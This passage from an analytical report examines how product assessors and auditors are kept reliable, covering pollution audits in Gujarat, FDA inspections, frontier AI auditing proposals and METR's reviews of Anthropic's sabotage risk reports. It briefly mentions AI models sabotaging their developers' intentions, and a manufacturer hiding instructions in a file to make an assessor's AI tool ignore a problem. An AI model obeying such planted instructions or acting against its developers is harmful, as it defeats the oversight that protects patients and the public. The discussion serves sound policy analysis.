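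Average pollution from the plants also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely because the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, cut their emissions. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The 0.21 figure is affected by a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings. They tentatively estimate the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300.

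Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three changes together, so they cannot tell which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect, but every auditor in the new system became eligible at once.

Gujarat's auditors already had the degrees and certificates that accreditation schemes usually demand, and those had not made their reports reliable.

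### Inspectors who return to the same site

Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, compared 4,767 FDA inspections of medical device plants with 2,863 recalls of devices from the same plants. Inspection results predicted later recalls when the investigator was new to the plant, but not when the investigator had been there before. A release from the study's publisher, INFORMS, *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), reports that the risk of a recall was 21% higher after an investigator's second visit to a plant and 57% higher after the third.

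Earlier research counted the violations that inspectors found. Ball points out in Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study* that a returning inspector may find fewer violations because the plant has improved, whereas recalls are hard to manipulate.

The researchers estimate that never sending an investigator to the same plant twice would prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20%, for $800,000 in extra travel. The benefit may be smaller. The appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* lists 3,197 first visits, 1,285 second visits and 285 later ones. If plants were otherwise alike and every visit after the second had the 57% increase, repeat visits would account for only about 8% of recalls. The FDA also did not assign investigators at random, and it may have sent the same people back to plants that were already in trouble. But even if the change prevented just 40 recalls a year,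 it would cost only $20,000 for each recall prevented.

### Training, team make-up and who pays

In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at nearly 6,000 suppliers to large companies. They compared different audits of the same supplier. Auditors found an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

| Feature of the audit | Violations reported |
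|---|---|
| At least one auditor had audited the supplier before | 4% fewer |
| The supplier or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | 6% more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | 7% more |
| One more course in auditing skills for the best-trained member | 2% more |
| More formal education | No clear difference |
| Unannounced visit | No clear difference |

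More experienced auditors also reported more violations, though each extra year added less than the one before. All these effects are small. A team would need about seven more training courses to report one more violation. The auditing firm mostly assigned people by language and availability, so comparisons between teams are fairly good, but nobody repeated the audits to count the violations the auditors had missed. A team that reports more violations may also just be stricter about trivial ones.

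Practical training in how to audit had a measurable effect, but formal education did not. This casts some doubt on rules that rely heavily on degrees, such as those for Europe's medical device reviewers.

### How far factory findings apply to software

The Gujarat result is most relevant to faults that an assessor could find with ordinary effort but has a reason to leave out of the report. A software laboratory whose fee doesn't cover all its tests is in much the same position as an auditor whose fee doesn't cover measuring a factory's smoke.

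Much of the difficulty in assessing software would remain even if assessors had better incentives. A second engineer with the same instrument can check a pollution reading within days, but no instrument counts the faults in a program, and two honest assessors can both miss the same fault. Better incentives would probably not have exposed the timing leak in Infineon's chips, because specialists believed the calculation was safe.

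A regulator could still have a second team reassess a random fifth of approved products, using the same files but without knowing what the first team found. Suppose the first team finds 20 faults, the second finds 15, and 10 faults appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's faults, so its 15 are probably about half of all the faults, which would put the total near 30. The teams found 25 different faults between them, so about five remain. This method assumes that the teams work independently and that every fault is equally easy to find. If some faults are hard for everyone to find, more than five remain.

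Gujarat's bonus would be harder to copy. Paying assessors for each fault they find would encourage them to list trivial ones, and paying them for agreeing with a second team would encourage them to report only obvious faults.

### In-house laboratories and shared specialists

A regulator with its own laboratory can run a product instead of reading the manufacturer's account of it, and its staff get regular practice at doing so. Work at the FDA's pump laboratory showed that this can reveal faults that document review misses, at least in one device. The main objection is the staff time required. Zhalechian, Saghafian and Robles (2024), in *Harmonizing Safety and Speed*, report that the FDA cleared more than 3,000 devices through the 510(k) route in 2022. If half of them contained software and each needed the 210 hours that one FDA analysis took, the work would occupy about 175 full-time engineers,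 nearly a tenth of the staff the FDA's device centre had before the 2025 cuts.

A laboratory could instead examine a random sample of products, plus any product that worries a reviewer. The random sample matters because reviewers who know little about software will not know which products to worry about.

Sharing specialists is cheaper than hiring them for every team. The FDA's digital health centre lends experts to its review divisions, and the US car safety regulator borrowed NASA engineers to examine Toyota's throttle. There appears to be no study of whether products reviewed with such help have fewer faults. An agency could automatically refer every product that contains a machine-learning model to specialists, instead of relying on generalists to ask for help, but it would need enough specialists to prevent a long queue.

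### Private review of devices, with the FDA checking

Congress created a programme in 1997 that lets private organisations review some low- and moderate-risk devices for the FDA. The manufacturer picks an FDA-accredited organisation and pays it directly. The organisation reviews the application and sends the FDA a recommendation, and the FDA makes the final decision.

The programme adds reviewers without adding government staff, and a private firm can pay engineers more than the FDA can. Its weakness, as in Gujarat, is that the company under review chooses and pays its reviewer. If the FDA repeats the whole review, it protects patients from a weak or lenient reviewer but loses most of the time it hoped to save. In its 2017 agreement with industry, the FDA set a goal of ending routine re-review.

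The FDA would do better to repeat a random sample of reviews than to repeat all or none of them. Suppose 5 of a firm's 50 reviews contain a serious mistake. If the FDA repeats 10 at random, it has a 69% chance of including at least one of the 5. It would still need reviewers with enough software expertise to recognise the mistake. Comparing recall rates would not show whether private reviewers do as well as the FDA's own, because private reviewers handle only certain types of device.

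### Rotation and pay

Rotation is better supported by evidence than most of these arrangements. A newcomer has no friendships at the company and no earlier approval to defend. But Gujarat's three-year rotation limit did not prevent false reports, presumably because each new auditor also wanted to please the plant. Adding one new person to the old team may not be enough either, since Short and colleagues found the drop in violations in audits where at least one auditor had returned.

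The objection is stronger for software than for factories, because a new assessor may need weeks to understand a large program, whereas a new inspector can notice a dirty clean room on the first morning. A reasonable compromise is to change the people who make the judgement and require the previous assessors to leave good notes and answer their successors' questions.

Higher pay should help regulators hire and keep people who could otherwise work for AI companies, but nobody seems to have measured how it affects the faults these staff find. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher fees alone would have improved Gujarat's audits, because auditors could have kept the extra money and gone on inventing readings. They cite research on hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when audits were fairly likely.

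More frequent checks are meant to keep assessors honest, but they don't teach assessors machine learning, so an agency without specialists still has to attract some. Paying 50 specialists $100,000 a year above the normal scale would cost $5 million a year, a modest sum for a large national regulator. Civil service pay rules and resentment among experienced reviewers who earn less are harder problems.

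### Accreditation for auditors of AI management systems

ISO/IEC 42006, the first international standard for accrediting AI auditors, concerns the certification of companies rather than products. Published in July 2025 (ISO, 2025), it adds requirements for the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, which describes how a company should manage its development and use of AI. The British standards body BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) links the need for specific competence criteria to the newness of this certification market.

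ISO's final draft has sections on general and specialised technical competence, how auditors demonstrate their knowledge and experience, conflicts of interest, and outside technical experts. It also has a compulsory annex on audit length, similar to the minimum times in the European notified bodies' code of conduct.

A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 is weak evidence about any single product. Suppose a company sells ten AI programs, one of which finds tumours. An auditor may confirm that the company has a procedure for testing its models and look at the records for two of them. The auditor does not have to run the tumour program, and the company could follow its procedure and still test on unrepresentative scans. ISO notes that schemes for certifying AI products can also use the standard, but someone would still have to assess the product.

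In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) rebuilt a program that recognises emotions in faces, originally part of an art installation, and assessed it with a detailed questionnaire from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The training and test data lacked the information on race and age needed to check whether the program treated groups fairly. Technical tests then revealed further problems, including inconsistent performance, that a review of the documents alone could have missed. However, this was one program, and its builders assessed it themselves.

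### Proposals for auditors of the most capable AI systems

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme for auditing the companies that build the most capable AI models. Auditors would earn accreditation in tiers, with endorsements for particular specialties. For example, an auditor might be qualified to examine how a company protects its models from theft, but not whether the models could help someone make a weapon.

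Brundage and colleagues propose that a non-profit body oversee the auditors of AI companies, with the power to revoke their accreditation. The government would have to approve the body's standards. The proposal is modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which has supervised the auditors of American public companies since an accounting reform in 2002. Under that reform, companies still choose and pay their auditors. Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

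Brundage and colleagues also define four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much an auditor could check. At the lowest level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the next level, auditors get more confidential information and the audit covers the company as a whole. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. They do not think the top two levels are feasible yet.

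Labelling the depth of an audit is a good idea, because a buyer could otherwise mistake a two-week review of documents for a thorough investigation. Accreditation tiers will be less useful if auditors can earn them with qualifications alone. American voting-machine laboratories face separate checks of their competence and their independence, and European laboratories for high-security chips must submit a pilot evaluation. An AI scheme could require both the separate checks and the pilot evaluation. Several of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain business from it, though they have more practical experience of this work than almost anyone else.

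### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, already reviews the AI company Anthropic's risk reports by agreement with the company. The arrangement began with a practice run on *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The report concluded that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models acting against the company's intentions was very low but not negligible, and Anthropic published METR's review alongside it.

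METR (2026) received an unredacted copy of a later report on sabotage in February and a revised copy in March, and reviewed both. In May, again with access to confidential material, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The updated version, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), concludes that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim.

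METR's willingness to publish such criticism counts in favour of the arrangement. But METR cannot stop Anthropic from releasing a model, and Anthropic decides whether to invite it back and what to share. A company with more to hide could decline to be reviewed. The reviews are therefore stronger evidence that specialists can do this work than that companies will voluntarily allow it.

### AI tools for assessors

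AI could help assessors decide where to look. Zhalechian and colleagues trained a model on more than 31,000 devices to predict recalls from what the FDA knew when each company applied. Given one device that was later recalled and one that was not, the model rates the recalled device as riskier 78% of the time. Under their proposed policy, the model would recommend clearing the safest-looking applications, rejecting the riskiest and sending the rest to experts. The researchers estimate from past data that this policy would have improved the recall rate by 32.9% and cut the FDA's workload by 40.5%.

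The model relies heavily on recalls of the older devices that an applicant names for comparison, rather than checking the new device for faults, so it could easily miss a new kind of software error. Manufacturers could also learn to name devices that improve their scores. Because the model is trained on recalls, it counts a device with an unnoticed fault as a success. It would be safer to use the scores to decide how closely to examine a device than to clear any device without an expert reading the file.

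AI systems can read a product's certification file and its code. They can now compare thousands of pages of requirements with the test results, point out a requirement that nobody tested, then write and run the missing test. This could make second assessments affordable for far more products, and it would help small authorities most.

Checking false alarms could take up much of the time a tool saves. Suppose a program has 10,000 sections of code, 10 of them faulty, and a tool flags 90% of the faulty sections and 1% of the sound ones. The tool will produce about 109 warnings, only nine of them real. An assessor who has dismissed 50 false warnings in a row may dismiss the next one too quickly.

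A more serious risk is that the developer and the assessor use the same AI model, which may miss the same fault twice, so the second check will add little. A manufacturer could also hide instructions in its file for the assessor's tool to ignore a problem. And assessors who leave the reading to a tool may lose the skill they need to judge its answers.

AI cannot supply evidence that nobody recorded. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) list poor records of training data and the lack of standard tools and measures among the main obstacles to auditing AI.

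Developers also use software to prepare for assessment. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 public tools that help developers work out what the Act requires of them. Most are questionnaires, and only two use AI. The researchers tested eight of the tools on six imaginary cases and found that the quality of the advice varied greatly. The tools covered a product's risk category better than data quality or cybersecurity, and the researchers warn that they may give developers a false sense of compliance. Assessors therefore can't assume from a tidy file that its author understood the difficult parts.

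### A proficiency test with ten planted defects

A proficiency test can measure whether an assessor finds defects, with or without AI tools. For example, the tester could plant ten defects in a technical file and a working program, and pass anyone who finds at least seven. One defect might be a test set that contains some of the training images, and another might be a deleted requirement.

If an assessor finds each defect with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of passing is:

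```
P(pass) = sum, for k = 7 to 10, of C(10, k) × p^k × (1 - p)^(10 - k)
```

k is the number of defects the assessor finds, and C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k defects from ten. For example, C(10, 7) = 120. The table compares a good assessor, who finds each defect with probability 0.8, with a weak one, who finds each with probability 0.5.

| Defects found | Good assessor (p = 0.8) | Weak assessor (p = 0.5) |
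|---|---|---|
| 7 | 20.13% | 11.72% |
| 8 | 30.20% | 4.39% |
| 9 | 26.84% | 0.98% |
| 10 | 10.74% | 0.10% |
| Chance of passing | 87.91% | 17.19% |

The test distinguishes good assessors from weak ones fairly well, but it fails about one good assessor in eight and passes about one weak assessor in six. With 20 defects and a pass mark of 14, the good assessor would pass 91% of the time and the weak one 6%. A longer test takes more work to write and keeps assessors away from real products for longer.

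The tester also has to count false alarms, because an assessor who objects to everything would find all ten defects. Because defects differ in difficulty, the tester should report which ones each person found as well as the total. If seven of the ten are easy, a weak assessor could pass without finding any of the hard ones.

Planted defects can test only whether assessors find faults that the tester already understands. Nobody could have planted Infineon's timing leak before Thomas Roche discovered it. Planted defects are also poorly suited to questions of judgement, such as whether scans from three hospitals are enough, because experts may disagree about the right answer.

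An assessor who knows about the test will also work unusually carefully. Gujarat's auditors, for example, might have measured pollution correctly in an announced test and then gone back to inventing readings. A regulator could test assessors under their normal deadlines by submitting the file as an ordinary application, as the journalists with the fictitious hip implant did. But the assessor's employer would have no real client to lose by refusing the product. To learn whether assessors report serious faults when an important client is paying, the regulator would have to re-examine real products that those assessors had approved.
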